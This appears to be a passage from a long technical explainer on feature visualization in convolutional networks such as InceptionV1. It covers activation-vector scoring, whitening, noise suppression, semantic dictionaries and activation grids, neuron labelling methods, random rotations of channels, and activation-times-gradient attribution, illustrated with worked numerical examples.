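The simplest score for step 4 is the dot product h·v. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, used it for a whole layer at once in a method they called caricaturization. They started from a photograph, took its activations as the target, and changed the image to increase the dot product with them, which exaggerated whatever the layer had detected in the photograph. The rest of the formula was the same as in their inversion method.

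The dot product can favour the wrong direction. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. An image that produces h = (3.6, 4.8) matches v's direction exactly, and its dot product is 0.6 × 3.6 + 0.8 × 4.8 = 6. An image that produces h = (10, 2) gets 7.6, although it excites the first channel five times as strongly as the second, and in v the second is the stronger one. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* therefore uses

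(h·v)^(n+1) / (|h| |v|)^n

which is the dot product multiplied n times by the cosine similarity of h and v. The cosine is 1 for (3.6, 4.8) and about 0.75 for (10, 2).

| Score | h = (10, 2) | h = (3.6, 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| n = 0 (dot product) | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| n = 1 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| n = 4 | 2.3 | 6.0 |

A larger n gives the angle more weight, but length still counts. At n = 1, a vector in the direction of (10, 2) again scores higher than (3.6, 4.8) if it is longer than 10.8. At n = 4, the value in the notebook, it has to be longer than 26. Using the cosine alone would create the opposite problem by ignoring length, as Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) point out in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*. The vector (0.06, 0.08) has a cosine of 1 with v, but an image that produces it barely activates the channels.

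The notebook also replaces any cosine below 0.1 with 0.1, though it computes the cosine without dividing by the length of the target. The floor is presumably for the early rounds, when the starting noise can produce activations nearly at right angles to the target. The fourth power of the cosine is then close to 0, and the score has almost no slope. With the floor, the search can follow the dot product until the angle improves.

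A single channel is the special case in which v has one non-zero entry. Directions can also be added. When Olah and colleagues added a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit, the search produced a black-and-white mosaic.

The same loop works for the network's output, where one can maximise either a category's logit or its probability. *Feature Visualization* recommends the logit. Maximising the probability gives worse images, and the standard explanation is that an image can raise one category's probability by lowering the logits of the others. For example, if two categories both have a logit of 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Raising the first logit to 4 increases the first category's probability to 0.88, but so does lowering the second logit to 0, which produces an image that shows only the absence of the second category. The article also mentions another explanation, that softmax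 is hard to optimise through.

### Whitening

Some channels in a layer tend to fire together, so the activation vectors from many photographs form a stretched cloud. Whitening makes this cloud round. To apply it, *Simple Activation Atlas* computes a table C of the average product of activations for each pair of channels, then multiplies v by the inverse of C before taking the dot product with h. This gives the same result as whitening both vectors and then taking their dot product.

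Suppose a layer has two channels, the average square of each is 5, and the average product of the two is 4, so they are usually active together. Multiplying v = (0.6, 0.8) by the inverse of C gives about (−0.02, 0.18), which puts nearly all of the target on the second channel. Most photographs that activate one channel also activate the other, so v is unusual because its second channel is more active than its first, and the new target favours images with this difference.

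*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* leaves open why whitening helps, but the example suggests that it may help by reducing the share of the dot product that comes from channels that fire for almost everything. If a few such channels dominate the dot product, different vectors should give similar pictures.

Whitening also cancels the arbitrary scale of each channel. The notebook's version does so only partly, because it still divides by the ordinary length of h, which depends on those scales.

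### Why plain optimisation produces noise

Without further constraints, the optimisation loop produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the network. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that cause a classifier to mislabel them. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out that photographs consist mostly of low frequencies (broad, gradual changes), while the gradient often has large high-frequency components.

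A toy unit with weights (4, −2, 4, −2) over a row of four pixels shows how this can happen. For a flat patch of brightness b, it outputs 4b. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so anyone who tested the unit on photographs would think it detects brightness. But its weights are the sum of (1, 1, 1, 1) and 3 × (1, −1, 1, −1), so it responds much more strongly to alternating pixels than to brightness.

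At (5, 5, 5, 5) the output is 20. A step of 0.1 along the gradient leads to (5.4, 4.8, 5.4, 4.8) and an output of 24. A step of the same length that brightened all four pixels equally would raise the output to only about 21.3. Photographs seldom contain alternating pixels, so training does little to remove the response to them, but gradient ascent exploits that response from the first step.

The architecture also contributes. Some convolutions move their window more than one pixel at a time. If the window is three pixels wide and moves by two, every other pixel falls under two windows and the rest fall under one. The gradient then tends to be stronger at alternate pixels, which produces a checkerboard pattern. Max pooling has a similar effect. Olah and colleagues think these checkerboards are an important part of the explanation, but don't claim they are the full explanation.

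### Ways of suppressing the noise

Most research on feature visualization before 2017 addressed this problem. The remedies range from weak constraints, which leave some noise in the picture, to models of real photographs, which determine much of what the picture looks like.

**Frequency penalties.** The total variation penalty from the inversion experiments is one way to penalise high frequencies. Other researchers blur the image a little after each step, which amounts to a penalty that grows with frequency. Both methods limit the alternating pattern in the toy example, but they also weaken real edges. A bilateral filter, which blurs an image while preserving its edges, does slightly better.

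**Random transformations.** Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or resizes the image by a small random amount, so only patterns that survive these changes keep raising the score. In the toy example, the image (5.4, 4.8, 5.4, 4.8) has an average brightness of 5.1, which contributes 20.4 to the output, and the alternation contributes the other 3.6. If the image shifts by one pixel, the unit receives (4.8, 5.4, 4.8, 5.4). The brightness still contributes 20.4, but the alternation now contributes −3.6. Over many random shifts, the alternation's contributions average to zero.

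Google researchers introduced random shifts, or jitter, in 2015. When Mahendran and Vedaldi tried jitter on AlexNet's output for "tree frog", the structures in the image became larger and crisper.

Any image can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies (its Fourier components), and the search can adjust the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. *Feature Visualization* scales the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy, unlike in photographs.

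The toy example has two patterns to adjust, the flat one and the alternating one. Suppose the flat pattern is typically ten times as strong in photographs. We can then write the picture as 10p × (1, 1, 1, 1) + q × (1, −1, 1, −1) and let the search adjust p and q. The unit's output is 40p + 12q, so a gradient step changes p by 40 for every 12 that it changes q. Because p is multiplied by 10 in the picture, brightness changes by 400 units for every 12 of alternation. When the search adjusted pixels directly, brightness changed by 1 unit for every 3 of alternation.

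The benefit comes from the scaling. If both patterns had the same scale, plain gradient ascent would take the same steps as it does with pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier form itself with suppressing noise, but their published algorithm doesn't include this scaling. The algorithm's random transformations may account for much of the improvement.

Colours need similar treatment because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and chose coordinates in which the colours are uncorrelated. For example, if there were only red and green, with a correlation of 0.9, a gradient that would have raised only red by 1 now also raises green by 0.9. This makes garish colours less likely.

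Changing coordinates in this way, which mathematicians call preconditioning, changes the path of the search, and so possibly which of several good images it reaches, but not which images score highest. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it is just slow. But when they turned off all the other remedies, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the noise.

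**Learned priors.** The strongest remedy is a second network that has learned what photographs look like. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues searched over the inputs of an image generator instead of pixels, and got images that "look almost real". Newer methods also use knowledge of real photographs. MACO fixes the strength of each wave at its level in natural images, and other methods use diffusion models.

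It is hard to tell how much of such an image comes from the generator, as with photographs reconstructed by a diffusion model. A generator that has learned to draw faces might well produce a complete face for a unit that responds to two dark spots above a dark line. A less attractive picture from a weaker prior can be better evidence of what the network responds to.

### The published settings

Olah and colleagues made most of the pictures in their article with preconditioning and random transformations, but no learned prior. They used Adam, a form of gradient ascent that adjusts the step size separately for each number it optimises. The atlas notebook uses the same optimiser and the same kind of coordinates, but takes fewer steps and transforms the image more heavily.

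| Setting | *Feature Visualization* | *Simple Activation Atlas* |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2,560 | 512 |
| Learning rate (Adam) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Padding around the image | 16 pixels | 2 pixels |
| First jitter | up to 16 pixels | up to 4 pixels twice, then up to 8 pixels three times |
| Scaling | 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05 | about 0.67 to 1.03 |
| Rotation | up to 5 degrees either way | up to 20 degrees either way |
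| Second jitter | up to 8 pixels | up to 2 pixels |

The program applies the transformations in the order the table lists them, with new random values at each step. The 2017 version crops the padding at the end.

These choices affect what the picture can show. If a unit responds only to lines within 5 degrees of vertical, random rotations of up to 20 degrees will often turn the lines out of that range, so the search is less likely to produce them.

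### In what sense the image is idealised

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes the result, "roughly speaking", as an idealised image of what would produce a particular activation vector. "Idealised" refers to several differences between this image and the photograph.

The optimised image omits much of the photograph because the score depends on only one position in one layer. If v came from the puppy's ear, the kitten need not appear. Parts of the ear's surroundings can still appear, because each position depends on a wide patch of the image and the channels may respond to what is usually found near an ear.

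The image is also exaggerated, because the score keeps rising as h gets longer. Bladon and Bent (2026) measured this exaggeration in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. TRIBE v2 is a brain encoder, a network that predicts how strongly about 20,000 points on the human cortex would respond to a video in a brain scanner. Its visual input is the activations of a video network called V-JEPA 2. They optimised a still image to raise the predicted response of a brain region that responds to faces, relative to the rest of the cortex.

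| Image | Predicted response of the face region |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The predicted response to the optimised image is about four times as strong as the predicted response to the photograph, or 3.6 times if measured from the noise level. The ratio is a rough indication because Bladon and Bent used only one photograph. They have also not tested whether the images have this effect on actual brains.

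A stronger response didn't always mean a clearer face. A colour version of the optimised image reached 0.343 but had high-frequency texture over the face, so Bladon and Bent preferred the greyscale version. Among their greyscale images, the one with the highest score wasn't clearly the most face-like. They recommend choosing examples by eye from several runs, and in their main figure they replaced one of the face images with the clearest face the method had produced. This makes the figure easier to read but weaker as evidence that the method finds faces, because the person choosing already expects one.

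The vector h that the final image produces may differ from v in direction as well as length. *Simple Activation Atlas* records only the score during the search, not how closely h matches v. A high score could come from a close match or from a very long h at a moderate angle to v.

Hamblin and colleagues plotted the activations that such searches reach, but only for pairs of units in InceptionV1. For each pair they tried 60 target directions, evenly spaced around a circle, with five random starts each and n = 4. The units in one pair respond to gratings of opposite orientations, and the search had great difficulty activating both at once. The units in another pair also seldom fire together on photographs, but the search could activate both. In a third pair, whose activations are uncorrelated on photographs, a stronger response from one unit came with a proportionally weaker response from the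 other in the search results.

So some combinations of activations may be impossible for any image to produce. A vector recorded from a photograph can be produced, since the photograph produced it. But an edited or averaged vector might not be, and the vectors in the 2019 atlas are averages. Printing the cosine of h and v beside each picture would be easy, and would help readers see which pictures to distrust.

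Erhan and colleagues ran a different check on their small networks, feeding each finished pattern back in and recording the other units' responses. The patterns mostly activated the units they were made for, which shows that they were specific. Specificity matters as much as a high score, because we can learn little about any one channel from an image that excites them all.

### Why not just look at photographs?

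The photographs in a dataset that activate a unit or direction most are real images, so there is no noise to suppress.

The main argument for optimisation is that it separates what causes a response from what accompanies the cause. Suppose a unit responds to water, and most of the photographs that activate it strongly also show boats. The photographs alone don't show whether the unit responds to the water, the boats or both. An optimised image starts from noise and gains only what raises the score, so if boats have no effect on the unit, there is no reason for one to appear. A stronger prior weakens this argument, because a generator trained on photographs may add a boat to any stretch of water.

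Optimisation can show that a direction responds to something other than its label. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained simple classifiers to tell from ResNet50's activations whether a photograph contained a given concept, such as a car. Each classifier defines a direction in activation space, which researchers often assume represents the concept. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues optimised images for these directions, the image for cars also showed road and vegetation, and the image for boats showed water.

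These additions evidently reflected the original directions, which depended a good deal on the concept's surroundings. For each concept, the researchers trained a second classifier whose "positive" examples were photographs without the concept that the first classifier had mistaken for it. The second classifier still recognised the concept 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the first and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two classifiers' directions was 0.62. Photographs of cars would have been harder to interpret than the optimised images, because most contain a road whether or not the direction responds to roads.

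Optimisation is also more flexible because it does not depend on which images are in the dataset. Researchers can use it to find how an image would have to change to activate a second unit as well, or to track how a unit changes during training.

Photographs have the advantage of showing moderate and weak responses, whereas optimisation usually gives only an extreme case. If a unit responds to several kinds of thing, its top photographs will also include several kinds, but a single optimisation usually produces only one. The documentation of Lucent, another code library for feature visualization, contains the same warning.

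### Several images for one unit

A single optimised image can mislead. Unit 143 in mixed4a appears to detect fur, but its ordinary optimised image also contains eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggest the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues optimised several images together and rewarded differences between them, all the images contained fur, but some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. The photographs that activate the unit were broadly consistent with fur detection, and they included one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

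The reward for difference is called a diversity term. For each image, the program first computes a table G, with one entry for each pair of channels i and j:

G_ij = Σ (activation of i at a position) × (activation of j at the same position)

The sum runs over all positions in the layer. The program then flattens each image's table into a vector and computes the cosine similarity between the vectors for every pair of images. The diversity term is the negative of the sum of these similarities, and the search maximises it together with the usual score.

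Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. Image A produces (1, 1) at both positions, image B produces (1, 0) and then (0, 1), and image C produces the same two vectors as B in the opposite order. Written row by row, the tables are (2, 2, 2, 2) for A and (1, 0, 0, 1) for both B and C. The similarity is 0.71 between A and B, and 1 between B and C. Moving the same features around therefore doesn't lower the similarity, so the search has to find images in which different channels fire or the channels fire together in a different way.

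The diversity term can add unrelated features, such as eyes, just because they make the images differ. It can also divide a unit's responses in unnatural ways. For a unit in mixed5a that responds to balls, the images show several types of ball but don't cleanly separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls. Olah and colleagues say they don't yet understand the benefits of different diversity terms very well.

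Methods that begin with photographs divide the responses more naturally. Wei and colleagues (2015) clustered the activations from the whole training set and optimised an image for the centre of each cluster. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) started separate searches from different kinds of photographs and obtained several distinct images for the "grocery store" unit. But these methods can only find kinds of image already in the dataset, so they may be less useful for predicting how the network will respond to new data.

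A whole activation vector should be a less ambiguous target than a single channel. Optimising for a channel that responds to both foxes and cars can produce an image of either. A vector recorded from a photograph of a fox also includes the activations of the other channels, many of which will respond to foxes but not to cars. The cosine in the score penalises an image that activates the shared channel but doesn't match the recorded pattern across the others.

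## One photograph as a dictionary of images and as a grid

InceptionV1 produces tens of thousands of activations per layer for a single photograph, so showing them as pictures requires choosing which pictures to make and how to arrange them. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* does this in two ways for a photograph of a puppy and a kitten. The semantic dictionary splits the activation vector at one position into single neurons and shows a picture of what each neuron responds to beside its activation, largest first. The activation grid shows one idealised image for each whole vector in the layer, placed at the vector's position in the photograph.

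A channel uses the same weights at every position, so the dictionary needs only one picture per channel, and the same pictures work for every photograph. For mixed4d, the dictionary requires 528 pictures in total, while the grid requires 196 new ones for each photograph.

### A dictionary with three entries

Suppose a layer has only three channels, whose pictures look like a floppy ear, fur and a dog's snout. Here are some invented activations:

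| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Dog snout | Length of vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The dictionary for A lists the ear (6), the fur (3) and the snout (2). The dictionary for B lists the same pictures in the same order, with each number doubled. In the dictionary for C, the snout comes first and the ear last.

In the grid, A and B have the same picture, apart from the effects of the random starting noise. Doubling the target vector doubles the score of every image, so the same image still scores highest. To show the difference in strength, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* scales the area of each cell by the length of its vector. B's cell therefore has twice the area of A's and is about 1.4 times as wide. C has a different picture in a cell the same size as A's.

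The grid loses the separate activations. A's picture may show a furry ear with a hint of snout, but nobody could work out the values 6, 3 and 2 from it. The vector (6, 4, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with A's vector and should give almost the same picture, although its snout activation is half of A's.

The dictionary gives each channel's activation but doesn't show what the channels look like in combination. A reader sees an ear, some fur and a snout side by side, and has to imagine what image would excite all three channels in those proportions. The dictionary also covers only one position, so it doesn't show where else in the photograph the ear detector fired.

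Readers of a real layer's dictionary will also miss information, because few people will read all 528 entries. Suppose five channels have activations of 6 and a hundred have activations of 1. The top five entries then account for 30 out of a total of 130, or 23%. The next layer adds up weighted activations, so the hundred weak channels could together matter more than the five strong ones, and a reader who stops after five entries would miss them.

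Both displays also depend on the arbitrary scale of each channel. If we multiply the snout channel by 10, A becomes (6, 3, 20), although the network's scores stay the same. The snout moves from the bottom of A's dictionary to the top. C becomes (2, 3, 60), so its cell is almost three times as large as A's instead of the same size. Dividing each activation by that channel's average over many photographs would fix this.

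In the grid, a vector's direction represents what the network detected, and its length represents how strongly. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that this separation isn't exact, because scaling up a layer's activations can switch units in later layers on or off. For example, a unit in the next layer might subtract 10 from the ear activation and then apply ReLU. It would output 0 at A and 2 at B, so only B would activate it, even though the grid shows the same picture for both positions.

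### From index numbers to pictures

When neuron 538 fires, a reader who sees something like a floppy ear in its picture can check whether the photograph has one at that position. A picture that doesn't fit, such as a car wheel on the puppy's head, would be easy to spot and worth investigating, but the neuron's number alone wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

Pictures also let us compare layers. Channel 12 of mixed3a has no particular relation to channel 12 of mixed4d, and the two layers' activation vectors have different numbers of entries, so we can't compute a cosine between them. But the pictures from every layer consist of pixels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* puts the grids side by side and shows a progression from edges in early layers to more complicated shapes and parts of objects in mixed4d.

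Some of this progression follows from the architecture, because a detector in mixed3a receives a smaller patch of the photograph than one in mixed4d, and that patch may be too small to contain a whole head. The grids don't show which edges contributed to which ears. Showing that requires attribution, which estimates how much one part of a network contributed to another.

### Images against words

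*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues for keeping each channel's picture in the dictionary instead of replacing it with a label such as "floppy ear", because words lose information. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounds them. A dictionary in words would give them all the same entry. Some familiar sights have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn abstractions that are alien to people, and there would be no words for these. The article describes images as the natural symbols for a network trained on images, and suggests audio clips for a network trained on sound.

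The first two examples are better arguments against short labels than against words. A sentence can distinguish long ears from short ones, and the article describes the shimmering light in about a dozen words. The possibility of alien abstractions is a stronger argument against words, but a picture of one might not help much either. Readers can misinterpret pictures too, as with the fur detector whose picture contained eyes.

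Words have the advantage that people can test them on new images. If a channel detects floppy ears, new pictures of floppy ears should activate it. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, turned this test into a search for labels. What they call a neuron is, in the convolutional networks they studied, a channel averaged over all positions. LINE works as follows:

1. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet categories, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random.
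2. A small language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new label of one to three words.
3. An image generator makes five pictures of whatever the label describes.
4. The network processes these pictures, and the neuron's average activation becomes the label's score.
5. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best labels, which LINE scores in the same way. The label with the highest score wins.

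For one neuron, the scoreboard included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search found "weightlifting". The summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower. On average, a quarter of the winning labels were new ones from the language model. A fixed list of ImageNet categories would have missed these new labels.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the labels by generating pictures from them and comparing how strongly the neuron responded to these pictures and to ordinary photographs. A picture made from LINE's label produced the stronger response 95% of the time, compared with 76 to 84% for three other labelling methods. This test favours LINE because LINE uses the same image generator to choose its labels. With a different generator, LINE's scores fell but stayed above the others'.

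They therefore ran a second test without generated images. Another network estimated how well the label fitted each photograph in a dataset, and they correlated these estimates with the neuron's activations. LINE had the highest average correlation of the four methods, but it was only about 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match. Errors in the other network's estimates lower this figure. Zaigrajew and colleagues take the result as evidence that their labels fit the full range of a neuron's activations, but such a low correlation is weak support. The labels evidently name something that excites the neuron strongly, yet they predict very little about how it responds to photographs in general. A single optimised image probably has a similar weakness, since it shows only what produces an extreme response.

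LINE's failures partly support the argument for images. The search can only find what the language model can name and the image generator can draw. The generator had trouble with abstract labels such as "weighted axis", and Zaigrajew and colleagues expect difficulties with medical and satellite images. LINE's pictures also often activated the neurons less than those of DiffExplainer, which uses gradients to adjust the text prompt given to an image generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the difference to visual artefacts that DiffExplainer exploits, but some of it might also come from features that are hard to put into words. For one neuron that responds to graduation clothes, they blame the difficulty of describing the feature and a poor set of starting labels.

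A label allows experiments that would be hard to design from a picture alone. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image editor to remove the labelled object from photographs and leave the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano reduced one neuron's activation to nearly zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. In other cases the editor failed to remove the object or introduced artefacts, so a failed test doesn't necessarily mean the label was wrong.

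*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses an optimised image as an intermediate step towards a text explanation. Its system, TEXTER, finds the six units that contributed most to a classifier's prediction and optimises one image to excite all of them. It then converts the classifier's features for that image into the format used by CLIP, the encoder that matches images with captions. From a list of 130 descriptions, it selects the three closest to the converted features. Given a photograph of a cat, an earlier method that used the whole photograph returned "cushions", while TEXTER returned "whisker spots".

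The optimised images preserve much of what led to the prediction. ResNet-50 put 92% of them in the same category as the original photograph. The figure for a transformer was only 11%, but it rose to 99% when Yamauchi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activation vectors in terms of a few learned directions.

The evidence for the text is weaker. Yamauchi and colleagues measured how well each method's descriptions matched TEXTER's own optimised images. For ResNet-50, the similarity was 0.227 for TEXTER, 0.207 for the earlier method and 0.205 for descriptions picked at random from the list. The margin is small, and TEXTER should be expected to score highest because it chooses descriptions for their similarity to those images. TEXTER also can't report a feature missing from the list, whose 130 descriptions are written by other models given the predicted category.

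Language models take words as input, so by the reasoning in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, text is the natural medium for explaining their activation vectors. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in text and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. This is like feature inversion with text in place of pixels, and the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation among the original vectors. However, a description can identify a vector without being true, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. When a passage mentions a historical dynasty, for example, the description may name a specific king who isn't in the passage. In *On the Monitorability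 of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the correct description beat descriptions of other vectors in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent descriptions containing one to four false claims only 56 to 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but adds more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, substantially improved accuracy by rewarding true claims near the end of training, though doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague.

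### When one picture isn't enough for a neuron

The semantic dictionary has one picture per channel, which it uses for every photograph. This works only if the channel responds to roughly the same thing each time and the picture shows what that is. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* names this as one of its two main concerns about whether readers can trust its displays. (The other is attribution.)

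Unit 55 in mixed4e, which responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, breaks the first condition. If its picture shows a fox, that fox could appear near the top of the dictionary for a photograph of a parked car, and a reader might conclude that the network had detected an animal. The activation grid is less likely to mislead here because its pictures have to match the whole vector.

The picture may also combine several things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* describes a unit in layer fc6 whose optimised image mixes a yellow dog and a bathtub. Starting the search from different kinds of photographs kept producing the same mixture, and the researchers were unsure what such units represent. Someone who found that picture in a dictionary couldn't tell whether the unit responds to dogs, to bathtubs or only to the two together.

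The earlier paper *Feature Visualization* provides the evidence for consistent meanings. It examined both optimised images and photographs, and concluded that many channels in InceptionV1 correspond to meaningful ideas, but that many others don't have as clean a meaning. Without a count of each, it is hard to say how often a dictionary entry would mislead.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that it can be useful to think of a unit as a detector even if it makes mistakes, and that the mistakes can be interesting. This is reasonable for a floppy-ear detector that sometimes fires for a scarf, but less convincing for unit 55, since neither "fox" nor "car" is a good approximation of what it does. For such units, the article suggests showing several pictures, or "rotating" the dictionary so that its entries are directions other than single channels.

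### Single neurons and other directions

Rotating a dictionary makes sense only if other directions are at least as meaningful as the channels. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found no difference between single units in the higher layers of networks and random combinations of those units. They suggested that the meaning is in the space as a whole rather than in individual units. If that were right, there would be no special reason to use single channels as the dictionary's entries.

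Bau, Zhou and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *Network Dissection* (2017). They measured how much the area of a photograph where a unit fires overlaps with the area that people have labelled with a concept. They then counted the different concepts that had a matching unit in a layer of AlexNet, and counted again after randomly rotating the activation vectors.

A rotation replaces every channel with a blend of channels. With two channels a and b, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

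r₁ = (a + b) / √2 and r₂ = (b − a) / √2

Suppose a detects floppy ears and b detects car wheels. A patch with an ear produces (3, 0) and a patch with a wheel produces (0, 3). The new unit r₁ responds equally to both, with a value of 2.12. If the ears and the wheels each cover 100 pixels, the area where a fires overlaps perfectly with the ears, while r₁ fires on 200 pixels, only half of which are ear.

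The rotation doesn't lose any information, because the original channels can be recovered from the rotated ones: a = (r₁ − r₂) / √2 and b = (r₁ + r₂) / √2. In general, if Q is the rotation and g is the rest of the network, the rotated activation vectors r can be passed to g(Qᵀr), where Qᵀ undoes the rotation before g is applied. The network then gives every photograph the same scores as before. Any fall in the number of matching concepts must therefore come from the choice of directions.

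After the rotation, the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the work, reports a significant fall in both networks tested. So single channels do seem special, at least compared with random directions.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Szegedy and colleagues judged directions by the photographs that activate them most, and people are good at finding something in common among a few photographs. Bau and colleagues required a match with a concept from a fixed list, which is stricter but misses anything not on the list. About a fifth of the concepts still had a match after the rotation, so some random directions are interpretable by their standard too. *Feature Visualization* also reports interpretable random directions, but the researchers picked its examples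 by hand, so they don't show how common such directions are.

A dictionary of channels can be better than one of random directions without being the best available. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* notes that researchers can often find directions that represent a single feature even when the individual units are polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has channels. Suppose a layer with two channels represents floppy ears as (1, 0), car wheels as (0, 1) and water as (0.7, 0.7). Each feature has its own direction, but the first channel responds to both ears and water, and the second to both wheels and water. Rotating the dictionary can't give each feature its own entry, because there would still be only two entries for three features.

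In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues argue that pictures of single neurons are insufficient and sometimes misleading, because some neurons respond strongly to very different things and neurons rarely fire alone. They propose looking instead for properties of an image, such as the angle of an edge, that explain much of the variation in the responses of a whole group of neurons.

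To find these properties, they recorded an activation vector from each of a million photographs. They used standard statistical methods to extract a few directions from these vectors, then optimised images for a series of points along each direction. If a direction represents the spacing of stripes, for example, the stripes should get closer together from one image to the next.

The first test used an artificial set of stripe and edge detectors that varied only in the spacing of the stripes, their angle, and which side of an edge was dark. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent, recovered all three. Principal component analysis, whose directions must be at right angles, missed the angle. Two other methods recovered none. The directions in a rotated dictionary therefore depend heavily on the method, and a poorly chosen method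 might produce directions no better than the original channels.

In the first two layers of InceptionV1, independent component analysis found all seven properties that Dey and colleagues expected, including several colour contrasts. But they judged success by looking at the images, and they acknowledge that people are more likely to notice a change they are looking for. They also took their list of expected properties from a study of individual neurons in those same layers. They had no such list for later layers, where units like unit 55 occur.

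## Combining the images with attribution and grouping

A picture of each channel shows what InceptionV1 detected in the photograph of the puppy and the kitten, but not how each detection affected the output. The floppy-ear channel may have raised the score for "Labrador retriever" or had no effect on it. Before 2018, most research on such questions dealt with a network's input and output, because people know what pixels and categories are. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that the same techniques become useful for hidden layers once hidden units have pictures. The article concedes that the calculations were already possible, but without pictures the results would have been hard to interpret.

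The article combines feature visualization with attribution and with matrix factorisation, which sorts thousands of neurons into a few groups.

### Activation times gradient

The article uses a simple attribution method and notes that others could replace it. This method multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes.

Suppose a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 6, and raising it by 0.1 would raise the Labrador logit by 0.05. The gradient is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5, and the attribution is 6 × 0.5 = 3. If the logit kept changing at that rate as the activation fell to 0, it would drop by 3. A neuron with a gradient of 0 has an attribution of 0, even if its activation is 12.

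These attributions are measured in logits, whereas activations have no unit. Multiplying the ear channel by 10 raises its activation to 60 and lowers its gradient to 0.05, so the attribution is still 3. Attributions therefore avoid the arbitrary scaling that affects the order of the semantic dictionary and the cell sizes in the activation grid.

The method can still give the wrong attribution because it uses only the gradient at the current activation. Suppose the logit rises by 1 for each unit of ear activation up to 5, then levels off. At an activation of 6, the gradient is 0, so the attribution is 0, even though setting the ear activation to 0 would lower the logit by 5. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along the path from 0 to the current activations and multiplies each activation by its average gradient. Here the gradient is 1 for five-sixths of the path and 0 for the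 rest, so the attribution is 6 × 5/6 = 5.

Attribution has no right answer in some cases. Suppose max pooling passes on the larger of two ear activations, 6 and 5. If we start from zero and add the 6 first, it gets all the credit and the 5 gets none, but if we add the 5 first, it gets 5 and the 6 gets 1. Integrated gradients doesn't resolve this, because it raises both activations in proportion, so the 6 is always the larger one and gets all the credit.

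Olah and colleagues discuss this problem, called path dependence, and acknowledge evidence that many attribution methods are unreliable. They don't think it dominates their results, because in their experience attribution from high-level features to the output is much more consistent than attribution to pixels. They consider attribution between adjacent layers even safer, because the relation between them is essentially linear. The relation is less clearly linear between InceptionV1's modules. In the design by Szegedy and colleagues, most of a module's channels come from two convolutions with a ReLU in between, and max pooling separates mixed4e from mixed5a. A single gradient can therefore miss interactions even between neighbouring modules.

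### By position, by channel and between layers

A layer like mixed4d has 103,488 neurons, so listing every attribution would overwhelm the reader. The simplest remedy is to add them up. Here is an invented layer with two positions and three channels. Each cell multiplies an activation by its gradient for the Labrador logit:

| | Floppy ear | Fur | Dog snout | Position total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
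| Position A | 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Position C | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 | 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 3.2 |
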